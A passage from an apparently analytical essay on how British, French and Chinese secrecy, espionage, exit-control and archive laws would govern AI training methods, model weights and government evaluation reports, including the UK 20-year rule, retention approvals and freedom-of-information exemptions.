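The government can also use contract law. George Blake, an intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and escaped to Moscow, published his memoirs in 1990. Their contents were no longer confidential by then. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) the House of Lords nevertheless let the government claim the money his publisher still owed him, because he had promised in writing not to publish official information during or after his service. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, thought an absolute rule against disclosure by intelligence staff made good sense.

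Suppose a GCHQ researcher finds a training method in 2027 and a company publishes the same method in 2029. The researcher may read the company's paper and could probably teach a class from it. But even if GCHQ had since declassified its own report on the method, telling the class that GCHQ had the method two years earlier would be an offence, because it would reveal something about the agency's work.

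### The National Security Act 2023 and the staff of AI companies

The 1989 Act hardly applies to an engineer at a laboratory with no government contract, but the espionage laws do. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939, which legislators had written with codebooks and sketches of naval bases in mind. Its main offences came into force in December 2023, and two of them matter for AI.

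The first offence concerns protected information, meaning information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. A person commits the offence by obtaining, copying, keeping or disclosing such information for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country, if there is a link to a foreign power. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A SECRET marking would be strong evidence that information qualifies, but the definition does not require one. Model weights that a private company kept on an isolated network at the government's request might therefore qualify, though no court has had to decide this.

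The second concerns trade secrets and requires neither a marking nor harm to national security. A trade secret is information that specialists in the field do not generally know, that has commercial value which would suffer if they did, and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. Unpublished training methods and closed weights both fit this definition well. Anyone who copies or discloses such a secret, and knows or ought to know that they are not authorised to, faces up to 14 years in prison if there is a link to a foreign power.

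Whether either offence applies depends mostly on that link. A foreign power can be a government, one of its agencies or its ruling party. The link exists if the person acts on its behalf, for example under its direction or with its money, or intends to benefit it. An engineer who takes a method to a competitor in California for a higher salary would normally face a civil claim, not a charge of espionage. The same engineer would be at much greater risk of an espionage charge if the new employer were a laboratory that a foreign government had funded to acquire the method. An engineer who posted the weights publicly out of a belief in open science would probably lack the link, even though a foreign government could download them.

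Neither offence has an end date, but the trade secret offence stops applying to a method once specialists generally know it, because it is then no longer a trade secret. The protected information offence may still apply after declassification, since officials may go on restricting access to an OFFICIAL document in the national interest. In most cases it would stop applying once the information is released to the public.

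The 2023 Act also extended section 5 of the 1989 Act, which now makes it an offence for a person to disclose anything they know, or have reason to believe, came from a breach of these espionage provisions. Unlike the rule for ordinary leaks, this offence has no damage test. A journalist who received a secret training method could therefore be in a worse position if a foreign agent had stolen it than if a civil servant had leaked it.

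### France: the offence ends with the classification

In France, the duty of secrecy depends on whether the information is classified. Article 413-10 of the penal code applies to people who hold a defence secret because of their profession, office or assignment, such as a defence ministry official or the sonar company's engineers. They face up to seven years in prison and a fine of 100,000 euros for destroying, copying or disclosing the secret without authority. If they do so through carelessness, the maximum prison term is three years.

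Under Article 413-11 of the French Penal Code, someone with no duty to guard a secret can receive up to five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros for obtaining it, copying it or making it public. In September 2023 police held the journalist Ariane Lavrilleux for 39 hours over reports that used leaked military documents to describe a French intelligence operation in Egypt. In January 2025 an investigating judge decided not to place her under formal investigation.

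French prosecutors don't have to prove that a disclosure did damage, because the official who classified the document has already made that judgement. Whistleblowing law excludes defence secrets, although intelligence staff may report some kinds of illegality to an independent oversight commission. While a classification lasts, French law is at least as strict as the British rules for ordinary officials, and its sentences are much longer.

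Neither offence covers disclosures made after the classification ends. Since the law of July 2021, classification ends no later than the day the document opens to the public in the archives, so from that day the engineer may, in principle, discuss it. Before that law, an engineer who discussed an open document risked prosecution if officials had not yet declassified it. A leak from before the classification ended would probably remain punishable until the limitation period ran out.

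Some duties remain, however. If the end date set by the document's author arrives before the document is open to the public, a civil servant still owes a general duty of professional discretion, which an employer can enforce by disciplinary action. The engineer's employer can still protect the same facts as a trade secret. Revealing an intelligence officer's identity is a separate offence, regardless of any document's classification.

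A harder problem arises when the same information appears in several documents. Suppose a training method appears in a classified report from 2027 and in a more detailed one from 2035. When the first report is declassified, the engineer may quote it, but the engineer also remembers the improvements in the second and cannot reliably separate the two from memory. It would be safest to say nothing until the second report was declassified too. French engineers might therefore stay silent longer than the end date on any one file suggests, particularly on a project that continued for decades.

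### China: a supervised period, then a continuing duty

China has separate rules for *shemi renyuan* (secret-cleared staff), who work in posts that involve state secrets. The State Secrets Law divides them into core, important and general staff according to how much they handle. They undergo a background review and training and sign a promise of secrecy. Under article 45, they need permission for every trip abroad, and the authorities must refuse permission if they think the trip would harm national security or seriously damage national interests.

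When these people leave their post, article 46 requires their organisation to take back all secret material and place them under a *tuomi qi*, a supervised period meant to let their knowledge go out of date. During that time they may not break the rules on taking jobs or travelling abroad. The 2010 version of the law already restricted jobs in this period, as NPC Observer's comparison shows. In 2024 the legislature added the travel restriction and an explicit statement that people must continue to keep the state secrets they know after the period ends. Serious violations go to the secrecy authorities.

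Chinese law does not fix the length of the supervised period. Official guidance has usually set it at three to five years for core staff, two to three years for important staff and one to two years for general staff. The guidance also bars people from joining foreign-owned companies and foreign organisations in China during this period. Chinese labour law limits ordinary non-compete agreements to two years. A core engineer on a classified AI project could therefore be barred from joining a foreign-invested laboratory for up to five years, more than twice as long as a commercial employer could demand. By then, much of what the engineer knew might be obsolete.

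In 2024 the legislature also added a sentence on compensation to article 43. If secrecy restricts a person's lawful rights, the person is to receive suitable treatment or payment under state rules. The law sets no amounts, so what the person receives depends on those rules and on the employer.

The duty that continues after the supervised period concerns state secrets, so it should end when the information stops being a state secret. Under article 20, information that an organisation decides to publish in the course of its work counts as declassified once it is officially published. On this reading, a former Chinese engineer may repeat what the authorities have announced, which a former British intelligence officer cannot safely do. A classified method that leaked onto a foreign website would not lose its status for that reason alone, and an engineer who confirmed that it was genuine could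 still be disclosing a secret.

Former staff may also find it hard to know when they are free to speak. Organisations must give written notice of changes in a secrecy term to the people entitled to know the secret, but the law is unclear on whether that includes somebody who left ten years ago. The penalties for a mistake can be severe. Under article 111 of the criminal law, supplying state secrets to foreigners normally brings five to ten years in prison and can bring life, and article 113 allows the death penalty where the harm is especially grave.

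### The 2026 travel curbs on Chinese AI staff

These rules apply only to people whose posts involve state secrets. Chinese AI companies have also faced similar-looking travel restrictions since 2025, but it is unclear whether these are related to state secrecy.

The first reports, in March 2025, concerned DeepSeek. Firstpost, citing the technology publication *The Information*, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some research staff. The stated purpose was to protect information that might amount to trade secrets "or even state secrets". The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government gave the order.

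On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to restrict overseas travel by AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In Bloomberg Law's version, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), unnamed sources said that people who do advanced AI work and whom the government considers strategically important need official approval before going abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

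Beijing had long imposed such travel limits on academics and executives of state firms. According to Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, the new limits differed by focusing on AI and extending to private business, though it was not clear whether the government chose people by seniority or by role. He also reported that officials had stopped the co-founders of Manus from leaving China during the dispute over the company's sale to Meta.

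Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the curbs now extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who needed approval even for short trips. According to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of that report, Bloomberg also said that the measures are not a general ban on travel and that it is unclear whether they apply to the families of everyone under restriction.

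#### Is there a secrecy designation behind them?

None of these accounts reports that officials have classified a company's AI work or formally named its researchers as secret-cleared staff. Bloomberg's phrase was "strategically important". Newtalk reports that officials see the executives' work as a matter of national security, which is close to the legal definition of a state secret but lacks formal classification. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* comes nearest. It reports that employers justify collecting passports because the work could give staff access to information that may be a state or commercial secret. This justification covers almost anything a laboratory does, and it would let an employer act without deciding which kind of secret was involved.

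A senior executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told Sing Tao Daily (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控*, 2026) that its secret-cleared staff, himself included, had been under exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. So some people in private AI companies have formal secrecy clearance, and had it before the recent curbs. His case may not be typical, though, because chip companies are more likely than chatbot companies to have government or military customers.

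The executive also said that his wife and children could travel normally and that his children could still apply to study abroad. This fits the State Secrets Law, since article 45 covers secret-cleared staff and does not mention relatives. The new restrictions on families must therefore have another basis, or none in published law. They are modest evidence that the wider curbs do not rest on secrecy designations alone.

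A newer regulation might supply the missing basis. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Under article 4, in the newsletter Sinocism's translation, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026) reports that the internet regulator told the public the rules targeted illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

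The new regulation does not fit the reported curbs well. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analysed it for the firm Han Kun, stress that it requires an actual violation and that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They also find that it creates no new general system of exit approval. The reports, however, describe people who have broken no rule having to ask permission to leave because of the work they do. Officials may be relying on a broader power in the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, which lets central departments stop people from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests, but none of the reports identifies it as the basis.

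The regulation could still matter to AI engineers once China's proposed export controls on AI take effect. An engineer who explained a listed training method to colleagues in Singapore might be exporting it, even without carrying a file. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, remote access or a portable device could count as a transfer, and to take particular care when a whole team relocates or somebody joins a foreign competitor. A violation could then bring an exit ban. The regulation sets no standard length for one, whereas bans for crimes committed abroad last between six months and three years.

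Song and Guan note that the authorities must normally tell the person the facts, the legal basis and the available remedies before imposing a ban, but that cases involving national security or a criminal investigation are exempt. Officials who regard AI work as a security matter could use that exemption often. A secret-cleared engineer leaves with a supervised period that has an end date, but no published rule sets such a date for a researcher on an informal list of strategic talent, who may also struggle to find out which department to ask.

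## The United Kingdom: the 20-year rule and the power to hold records back

The Official Secrets Act 1989 sets no date on which a former official may speak, but the Public Records Act 1958 sets a deadline for the official's papers. Government departments must send records selected for permanent preservation to The National Archives, the state archive at Kew in London, by the time the records are 20 years old. Newspapers call this the 20-year rule. Many records open at that point, but a department can get permission to keep a record for longer, The National Archives can accept a record and keep it closed to the public, and some departments miss the deadline.

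### From the office to the reading room

Every department has a departmental record officer, who looks after its files in any format. The National Archives describes two reviews of paper records. The first takes place about five years after a file is created, when it is no longer in daily use, and staff destroy whatever has no further value. The second takes place close to the 20-year deadline, when enough time has passed for officials to judge which papers matter historically.

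Officials make this choice under The National Archives' *Records collection policy*, which favours papers on how ministers reached their decisions, the research behind those decisions, and significant records on defence and foreign relations. Routine case files and internal administrative records are normally destroyed. The National Archives' *'20-year rule' frequently asked questions*, written in 2012, reports that departments expected to review 3.3 million records earlier than planned and to send an extra 45,000 a year to the archives over ten years. This implies that about one record in seven would be kept.

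Officials then read the selected records for anything still sensitive. They can transfer a record as open, black out passages, ask for the whole record to stay closed, or apply to keep it in the department. Most records are open when they are transferred.

Suppose the AI Security Institute finishes a report in 2026 on how far a model helped its testers towards a biological weapon. The institute is part of a government department, so its papers are public records. Officials would first review the report in about 2031, and if they selected it, they would have to transfer it by the end of 2046. The Act dates a whole file by its newest document, so if testers kept adding to the report's file until 2034, the deadline would move to the end of 2054.

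Digital records can reach the archives much sooner, partly because old file formats become unreadable. In March 2026 the archives received the records of the Dawn Sturgess Inquiry, which examined a death from nerve agent poisoning in 2018, and published them the same day, according to The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The 20-year rule does not stop a department from releasing a record early.

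### How 50 years became 20

Until 1958 departments had no general duty to hand over their papers. In 1954 a committee under Sir James Grigg, a former head of the War Office, recommended that departments transfer records after 30 years and that the public see them after 50. The Public Records Act 1958 followed this advice, giving the public its first general right of access. The National Archives' *History of the Public Records Acts* records that Parliament cut the 50-year wait to 30 years in a 1967 Act, which took effect in January 1968.

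In October 2007 the Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, announced an independent review of the 30-year rule, led by Paul Dacre, then editor of the *Daily Mail*. The review reported in January 2009 and recommended 15 years. The government chose 20 years that June, along with stronger protection for some subjects, notably correspondence with the royal family.

Parliament passed the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* in the last days before that year's general election. Section 45 replaces "thirty years" with "20 years" in the 1958 Act and lets ministers phase in the shorter period. Soon after the election, *Unfinished Business*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, noted that nobody knew when, or whether, ministers would bring the section into force.

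The phase-in began in 2013 and required departments to transfer two years' worth of records each year. *Records Review* (Allan, 2014), a study for the government by the former senior civil servant Sir Alex Allan, gives a timetable that starts with files from 1983 and 1984 and reaches those from 2001 and 2002 in 2022. Since 2023, departments have had to transfer one year's worth annually, so files from 2006 are due by the end of 2026.

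The 2012 estimate put the cost of this first transition at between £34.7 million and £38.5 million, and the extra paper needed ten kilometres of shelving. Most of the work in opening old files is reading them, so a shorter secrecy term only helps if a department has people to read them.

### Why the rule declassifies nothing by itself

Neither the 1958 Act's transfer rule nor section 45 mentions classification, so a SECRET marking does not lapse when a document turns 20 years old. The transfer rule determines where a selected record must be kept, and since January 2005 the Freedom of Information Act 2000 has determined what the public may read. The National Archives' *PRA FAQs* list public release among the matters the 1958 Act does not determine.

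The most sensitive files may not reach the archives. The National Archives says it cannot adequately protect records that could compromise national security or defence, and it tells departments to keep them, with ministerial approval, until they become less sensitive. A file that still deserves its SECRET marking therefore stays in the department at 20 years, and someone there has to decide that the danger has passed. A forgotten British document keeps its marking, unlike a French one with an end date.

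### Permission to keep a record

Section 3(4) of the 1958 Act lets a department keep a record past the deadline ("retention") if it needs the record for its administrative work or if the record "ought to be retained for any other special reason". The Act does not define a special reason or set a maximum period. The department must inform a minister of the facts and get approval. For government departments, that minister is now the Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport.

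The departmental record officer applies through The National Archives, whose staff examine the application first. It then goes to the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives, an independent body under the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England. Its members include academics, archivists and former officials. The Council can question the department before making a recommendation, and the Secretary of State decides.

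Approval usually lasts at most ten years, and departments typically ask for one to five, according to the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives' *22nd Annual Report 2024-25*. When the period ends they must apply again, and the Act does not limit how often they can do so. The AI Security Institute's report could therefore stay in the department until 2051, and then until 2056, as long as officials could give a reason each time.

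The Council's reports for the last five years give these figures for retention applications:

| Year | Considered | Queried by the Council | Withdrawn after a challenge | Unresolved at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 734 | 77 | 3 | 8 |
| 2022-23 | 1,315 | 150 | 15 | 74 |
| 2023-24 | 670 | 257 | 10 | 11 |
| 2024-25 | 1,076 | 209 | 23 | 7 |
| 2025-26 | 1,132 | 306 | 9 | 96 |

The Council does not publish a count of refusals, so the closest measure is withdrawals. Departments withdrew 60 of the 4,927 applications in these five years, just over 1%. The Council scrutinises applications more than this low rate suggests. In 2025-26 it queried more than a quarter of them, and it accepted 201 of those only after the department had clarified or amended its case. An amendment might shorten the period or drop some files, but the figures do not show how often either happened. The Secretary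 of State followed the Council's advice in both of the last two years.

#### The blanket approval for security and intelligence

Records about security and intelligence do not go through this process. Since 1967 ministers have approved the retention of the whole category in advance, instead of file by file. The latest approval named in the Council's reports is an instrument of 2011. According to The National Archives, the Council does not advise on records held under it, so nobody outside government checks the reasons for keeping a particular file. The table above does not count these files.

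For AI work, the blanket approval may matter more than the ordinary procedure. It would almost certainly cover GCHQ's own AI research, and probably other departments' papers about that research. If the AI Security Institute tested the model alone, its officials would have to explain to the Council why they wanted to keep the report, but if GCHQ had helped, they could argue that the file concerned intelligence work and avoid the Council. I know of no department that has done this with AI papers, and the institute's first files are not due until the end of 2043.

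The approval allows agencies to keep files but does not require them to. MI5 has transferred many of its older files to Kew, and in 2025 it lent original case files and spy equipment for an exhibition there. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, generally does not release its files. Both agencies decide what to release and when, and researchers cannot compel them to transfer anything.

The Council reported in 2026 that the Cabinet Office and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) seemed to apply different standards to papers that might damage foreign relations. One might keep a file for security reasons where the other would transfer it to Kew as a closed file. The choice affects readers because an independent panel considers requests for closed files at Kew, but not for files that departments retain.

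### Late without permission

Departments keep some records past the deadline without approval, which breaches the 1958 Act. The Act provides no penalty, so the remedies are publicity and pressure from the Council. Each year The National Archives asks public bodies how many records they still hold, and its *Information Management Report* separates overdue records that have approval from those that don't.

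The FCDO is the most worrying case. In May 2025 its records team told the Council that it might be unable to meet its legal duties on record-keeping. The Master of the Rolls wrote to the department's top civil servant and received a reply in September, but the Council was still concerned when it reported in 2026. In the meantime, the FCDO (2025) pushed the completion date for its review of the former Foreign Office's high-priority files (1996–2002) back to 2029. Files from 1996 were due by the end of 2019. A 1996 file reviewed in 2029 will be 33 years old, so its readers will have waited longer than under the old 30-year rule. The department may have permission to keep some of these files past the deadline.

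The Ministry of Defence is doing better. It reported for 2024 that it had finished reviewing its records from 2003 and was reducing its older backlog, but warned that more overdue records might be found because of its size and history.

The National Archives' *List of FCDO, MOD, Cabinet Office records*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, reports that a preliminary search of the public catalogue found more than 14,000 records from the three departments whose approved retention had run out by 2022. That count is now several years old and covers only files in the catalogue, while the worst failures have involved files outside it. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans over torture under colonial rule, the Foreign Office admitted that it held thousands of colonial files that it had never transferred.

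A backlog delays readers' access just as a longer secrecy term would, but without anyone deciding to delay it. AI work could make backlogs worse, because a single evaluation can produce thousands of pages of model output that someone must read, or trust software to read, before release. The Council expects records created digitally to keep causing departments difficulty, and the archives are already testing AI to help the environment department choose which records to keep.

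### Exemptions that end and exemptions that don't

Anyone can request a record under the Freedom of Information Act from the day it is created, without waiting 20 years. The Act continues to apply if the department retains the record, and the department can refuse a request only under one of the Act's exemptions. Some exemptions expire after a fixed period, counted from the end of the year in which the record was created. The National Archives notes that the expiry applies to information held by any public authority, so a department cannot prolong these exemptions by keeping the file.

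| Section | Subject | When the exemption lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 35 and 36 | Policy-making, frank advice and the conduct of public business | 20 years, or 30 for some Northern Ireland matters |
| 42 | Legal advice | 20 years |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | 30 years |
| 31 | Law enforcement | 100 years |
| 41 | Information that somebody gave in confidence | Never |
| 23, 24, 26 and 27 | Security bodies, national security, defence, international relations | Never |

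Most classified information falls under the last row.

Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that came from or relates to MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the special forces or certain similar bodies. Officials can withhold it without showing that release would do harm or considering whether the public would benefit. The agencies are outside the Act, so the section mainly protects their papers in other departments' files. The exemption weakens once a record more than 20 years old is in The National Archives, because officials must then weigh the public interest. If the department retains the record instead, the exemption keeps its full force, which gives a cautious department a good reason to retain it.

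Section 24 covers other information that officials must withhold to safeguard national security. They have to weigh the public interest, but the balance usually favours secrecy if the risk is real. In 2026, officials would have a strong case for withholding prompts that got past a model's safeguards. By 2046 the model will probably be obsolete, and they would need to argue that the same prompts still worked on a system in use, or that the answers they produced were dangerous in themselves. The second argument could hold for a very long time if the answers describe a biological weapon.

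Section 26 applies if release would be likely to harm the country's defence or the effectiveness of British or allied forces. It would cover the performance figures of the company's submarine-recognition model for as long as similar submarines were at sea. Section 27 applies if release would be likely to harm the country's relations with other states or international organisations. It also protects confidential information obtained from them, whether or not its release would do harm. A joint evaluation with the American government's testers could fall under both parts of section 27.

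None of these four exemptions has an end date, but three of them depend at least partly on harm or the public interest, and both can change. When somebody asks for a closed file, the department must assess it again. If nobody asks, the file can stay closed after the reason for closing it has disappeared.

How long each page of the evaluation report could be withheld also depends on which exemption applies. Officials might use section 36 to withhold the page showing that the testers had only a week, arguing that publication would discourage frank reporting. That exemption would lapse at the end of 2046. They could withhold pages to protect the developer's commercial interests until the end of 2056. The dangerous pages could stay closed indefinitely. This is better than the broad marking definitions suggest, because embarrassment alone is not an exemption.

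Section 41 could change this result. Laboratories often give testers access to unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, and the section exempts information that a company supplied under such an agreement if the company could sue over its release. The exemption has no time limit. A company would find it harder to sue over a method that had become common knowledge, but it might still have a case over details that nobody else had published.

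### Challenging a refusal

A person whose request fails can ask the department to reconsider and then complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, who can order release. Either side may appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, and then to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. Complaining to the Commissioner is free, but a case that goes through every stage can take years.

When a request concerns a closed file already at Kew, a panel of three Council members considers the department's reasons before The National Archives refuses the request on public interest grounds. In 2025-26 the panels looked at 680 cases and seriously challenged 68 of them, and as a result six files opened in full and 13 in part. The panels challenged the international relations exemption most often, 32 times, the defence exemption three times, and the two security exemptions not at all. Departments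 probably keep most security files themselves, so few come before a panel.

There is no equivalent appeal against retention. A researcher who objects to it can ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether the decision was lawful and rarely whether it was wise. Making a freedom-of-information request for the contents is easier, but the request has to describe the information sought. Departments may also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold any information about security, defence or foreign relations, so somebody who asks whether GCHQ has tested a particular model may learn nothing.

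Ministers have two further powers. Under sections 23 and 24, a Cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can sign a certificate that is legally conclusive proof that the exemption applies. The Commissioner or the person who requested the information can appeal to the tribunal. The tribunal can overturn a national security certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing it, which is much harder to prove than that the minister was wrong.

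The other power is the veto in section 53. When the Commissioner orders a department to release exempt information, a Cabinet minister or the Attorney General has 20 working days to overrule the order. Ministers have used the veto a handful of times, the first in 2009 to protect Cabinet minutes on the invasion of Iraq. In *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015) the Supreme Court quashed a veto that had blocked the release of letters from Prince Charles to ministers. A tribunal had ordered their release after a full hearing, and the Attorney General had overruled it because he disagreed. The veto has since been of little use against a tribunal, but a minister could still use it against the Commissioner to block the release of an AI evaluation.

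### Which AI material counts as a public record

These rules apply only to public records, and most AI work in Britain does not produce them. The 1958 Act covers the records of government departments, courts, the armed forces, the National Health Service and many other bodies. It does not cover a company's own files, so a private laboratory can keep its training method secret for 50 years, or delete the only description of it at any time, without breaching the 20-year rule or needing the Council's approval. University records are also outside the Act, although universities must answer freedom-of-information requests.

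The 1958 Act does not cover corporate bodies at arm's length from ministers unless Parliament or the government adds them. If ministers turned the AI Security Institute into an independent corporation, its new records would have no 20-year deadline unless the founding law set one. Few people would notice such an omission when the law was passed.

It is less clear whether the Act covers work that passes between a company and the state. The Act covers records that belong to the Crown, including records held in departments. A report that civil servants write about a company's model is clearly covered. Weights that the company lends them for testing probably are not, because the company still owns them and will want them returned or deleted. For the submarine-recognition model, coverage would depend on whether the contract gave the Ministry of Defence the adapted weights or only the right to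 use them. These are inferences from the Act's general definition, which no court seems to have applied to a model.

Even if the weights belonged to the Crown, officials would have to select them, because the transfer duty covers only records chosen for permanent preservation. The collection policy accepts records in any format, including "model format", which presumably means physical models such as architects make. The policy favours evidence behind policy decisions, so the evaluation report has a good chance of being selected. The case for selecting weights is weaker, because a reader learns little from them without the software and hardware to run them, and the archives may refuse formats that they cannot preserve.

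The size of AI models is another problem. The largest single digital transfer the archives have received, the records of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, was 1,100 gigabytes. A model with two trillion parameters is about 2,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Departments must destroy or give away what the archives do not select, so a government model might not exist by the time anyone wanted to declassify it.

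Prompts and outputs are more clearly covered, at least by freedom of information law. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, confirming that people can request anything civil servants generate with AI for their work, along with the prompts they used, and that a public body must search the AI tool itself if the tool stores past conversations. An output is not exempt just because it is wrong. The ICO also wants officials to move such material into their ordinary records system and set a period for keeping it. They may delete it once that period ends, so the logs of a 2026 test could be gone long before the review in the 2040s.

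There seems to be no British guidance on whether code, weights or test logs are public records. Advice from The National Archives on AI output deals with copyright instead. The Act's definition of a record includes anything that conveys information "by any other means whatsoever", which easily covers source code. In August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which applies the American definition of a record to AI inputs, outputs, data, audit trails and software. A British record officer has to answer the same questions from an Act written in 1958, and two departments could reasonably reach different answers about the same kind of file.

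## France: the 50-year rule and exceptions with no end date

French archive law is more direct than the British 20-year rule because the heritage code (*code du patrimoine*) gives everyone a right to read public archives and sets when that right begins for each kind of sensitive document. A classified document normally opens after 50 years, but since July 2021 some military and intelligence papers can stay closed until an event with no fixed date. Papers that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction never open.

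### Open by right after a waiting period

Article L213-1 of the code makes public archives open by right. Public archives are the documents that the state, local authorities and other public bodies produce in their work, plus those of private organisations that run a public service. They include the defence ministry's papers on a sonar model and a public research institute's test reports. A private laboratory's notebooks are included only if the laboratory is carrying out a public service.

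Article L213-2 delays the right for documents whose release would harm particular interests. Archives d'Alsace's *Principaux régime de communicabilité des Archives publiques*, a guide for readers, counts five special periods of between 25 and 120 years. These are the ones most likely to affect AI work:

| Waiting period | Documents |
|---|---|
| None | Anything that no exception covers |
| 25 years | Government deliberations, foreign relations, trade secrets |
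| 50 years | Defence secrets, and papers affecting state security or fundamental foreign policy interests |
| 75 years | Police investigations and court cases |
| 100 years | Defence secrets that endanger people who are named or easy to identify |
| No end | Information for making, using or locating weapons of mass destruction |

The 50-year period runs from the date of the document or, if it belongs to a file, from the date of the newest document in the file. If French government testers classified an evaluation report in March 2026, it would open in March 2076. If a colleague added a note to the same file in 2034, nothing in the file would open until 2084. A ministry that retrains a model every year and keeps all the paperwork in one file could therefore keep postponing the opening date without meaning to.

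Fifty years is meant to be the maximum length of a classification. Bédague (2021), a senior official of the national archives administration, says in the presentation *Un an d'actualités juridiques* that under IGI 1300, the instruction on defence secrecy, the end date an author writes on a classified document must fall before the 50 years are up, and well before in the great majority of cases. A training method classified until 2036 could be released then if an official found no other reason to withhold it. The developer's trade secrets in the same file would be protected for 25 years, slightly less time than in Britain.

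### The dispute over IGI 1300

For about a decade the government required a step that the code did not mention. Parliament had set the 50-year period for defence secrets in 2008. In November 2011 the Prime Minister approved a new version of IGI 1300, under which nobody could read a classified document, however old, until the authority that had issued it formally declassified it by confirming that the 50 years were over and stamping it "déclassifié". This held back papers that the public already had a right to read. *Secret défense, la bataille des archives* (2021), an article by the French Human Rights League (LDH), reports that archives phased in the procedure between 2013 and 2018.

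Many archives did not apply the rule strictly until 2020. From 1 January that year, the defence ministry's historical service refused to release even Second World War documents if they had not been declassified, according to a question from the deputy François Cornut-Gentille, published by the Assemblée nationale as *Archives SHD restriction accès*. Le Monde (2021) found a national archives employee who had started the declassification procedure for police notes on Marshal Pétain's travels in 1941 and 1942 because they were marked "secret". Céline Guyon, president of the French archivists' association, told the newspaper that her colleagues had to chase authorities that should have declassified the papers before sending them to the archives.

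Ministers replied that the instruction was not the cause. In one written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that the instruction added nothing to existing law, and in another it blamed the penal code. The code's secrecy offences cover classified documents of any age, so an archivist who handed over a marked note from 1942 might in theory commit a crime. On this view, the stamp protected the archivist. The worry was reasonable, since the penal code and the heritage code did seem to conflict. But the government had settled the conflict against readers without asking parliament, and its remedy depended on officials who had no deadline for replying.

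In March 2021 President Macron allowed archivists to declassify papers up to 1970 by the box instead of page by page. Historians were unimpressed, partly because the defence archives had already been doing this for months.

In September 2020, the archivists' association, an association of contemporary historians, the Association Josette et Maurice Audin and a group of individual researchers challenged the 2011 instruction before the Conseil d'État. Maurice Audin was a mathematician who disappeared in French army custody in Algiers in 1957. The government issued a replacement in November that kept the requirement, and the challengers contested that too in January 2021.

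At the hearing on 16 June, the rapporteur public, a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, recommended annulment. The claimants' press release, *Le rapporteur public du Conseil d'État désavoue le gouvernement* (Collectif « Accès aux archives publiques », 2021), described his terms as extremely severe for the government. The court followed his recommendation on 2 July, one day after the new version took effect.

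In *Association des archivistes français et autres* (2021), the Conseil d'État held that the instruction contradicted article L213-2 by making declassification a condition of access. Under that article, classified archives open by right after 50 or 100 years even if nobody has declassified them, except those on weapons of mass destruction. Ministers had approved the instruction by order, and an order cannot override a statute.

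The ruling annulled only article 7.6.1 of the instruction, the part on old archives. The judges did not examine the argument that the requirement restricted free expression. The claimants also wanted the Conseil constitutionnel, which rules on whether statutes are constitutional, to review the secrecy articles of the penal code because those articles set no time limit. The judges refused because that body had upheld the same articles in 2011. The decision protected readers against restrictions imposed by ministers, but parliament could still restrict access by law and was already debating a change to the 50-year rule.

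### Article 25 of the law of 30 July 2021

Parliament made the change in a law on terrorism and intelligence, published in the Journal officiel as *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021). Article 25 automatically ends a document's classification on the day the document becomes open by right. For police and court papers that stay closed for 75 years, it ends the classification after 50, so a ministry that wants to open them in the remaining 25 years no longer has to declassify them first.

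The same article lets some documents stay closed beyond 50 years. Its five clauses cover four subjects, because two of them deal with intelligence.

| Clause | Documents | Closed until |
|---|---|---|
| a | Technical characteristics of military installations, civil nuclear sites, large dams, French embassies and consulates, and places of detention | A published act records that these sites, or others with similar characteristics, are no longer in such use |
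| b | Technical design of weapons and similar equipment, and procedures for using them, if the equipment is on a list that the defence minister revises yearly | The armed forces stop using the equipment |
| c | Papers that reveal the operational procedures or technical capabilities of the main intelligence services | These lose their operational value |
| d | The same for certain other services, named by decree, whose main work is intelligence | These lose their operational value |
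| e | Organisation, operation and protection of the nuclear deterrent | These lose their operational value |

The main services in clause c include the foreign intelligence service (DGSE) and the domestic one (DGSI). Clause d covers two police intelligence services. A document can fall under any of the five clauses without ever having been classified, but its release must still harm one of the interests that the 50-year period protects. Deputies added that condition through *Amendement no CL105* (Jumel, Buffet and colleagues, 2021), which they had worked on with the archivists and historians who were suing the government.

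The law does not close archives that were already open. A document that had passed 50 years before the law took effect stays open if it had never been classified or if officials had formally declassified it. A document that had passed 50 years by then but still carried its classification could fall under the new clauses.

#### Objections and replies

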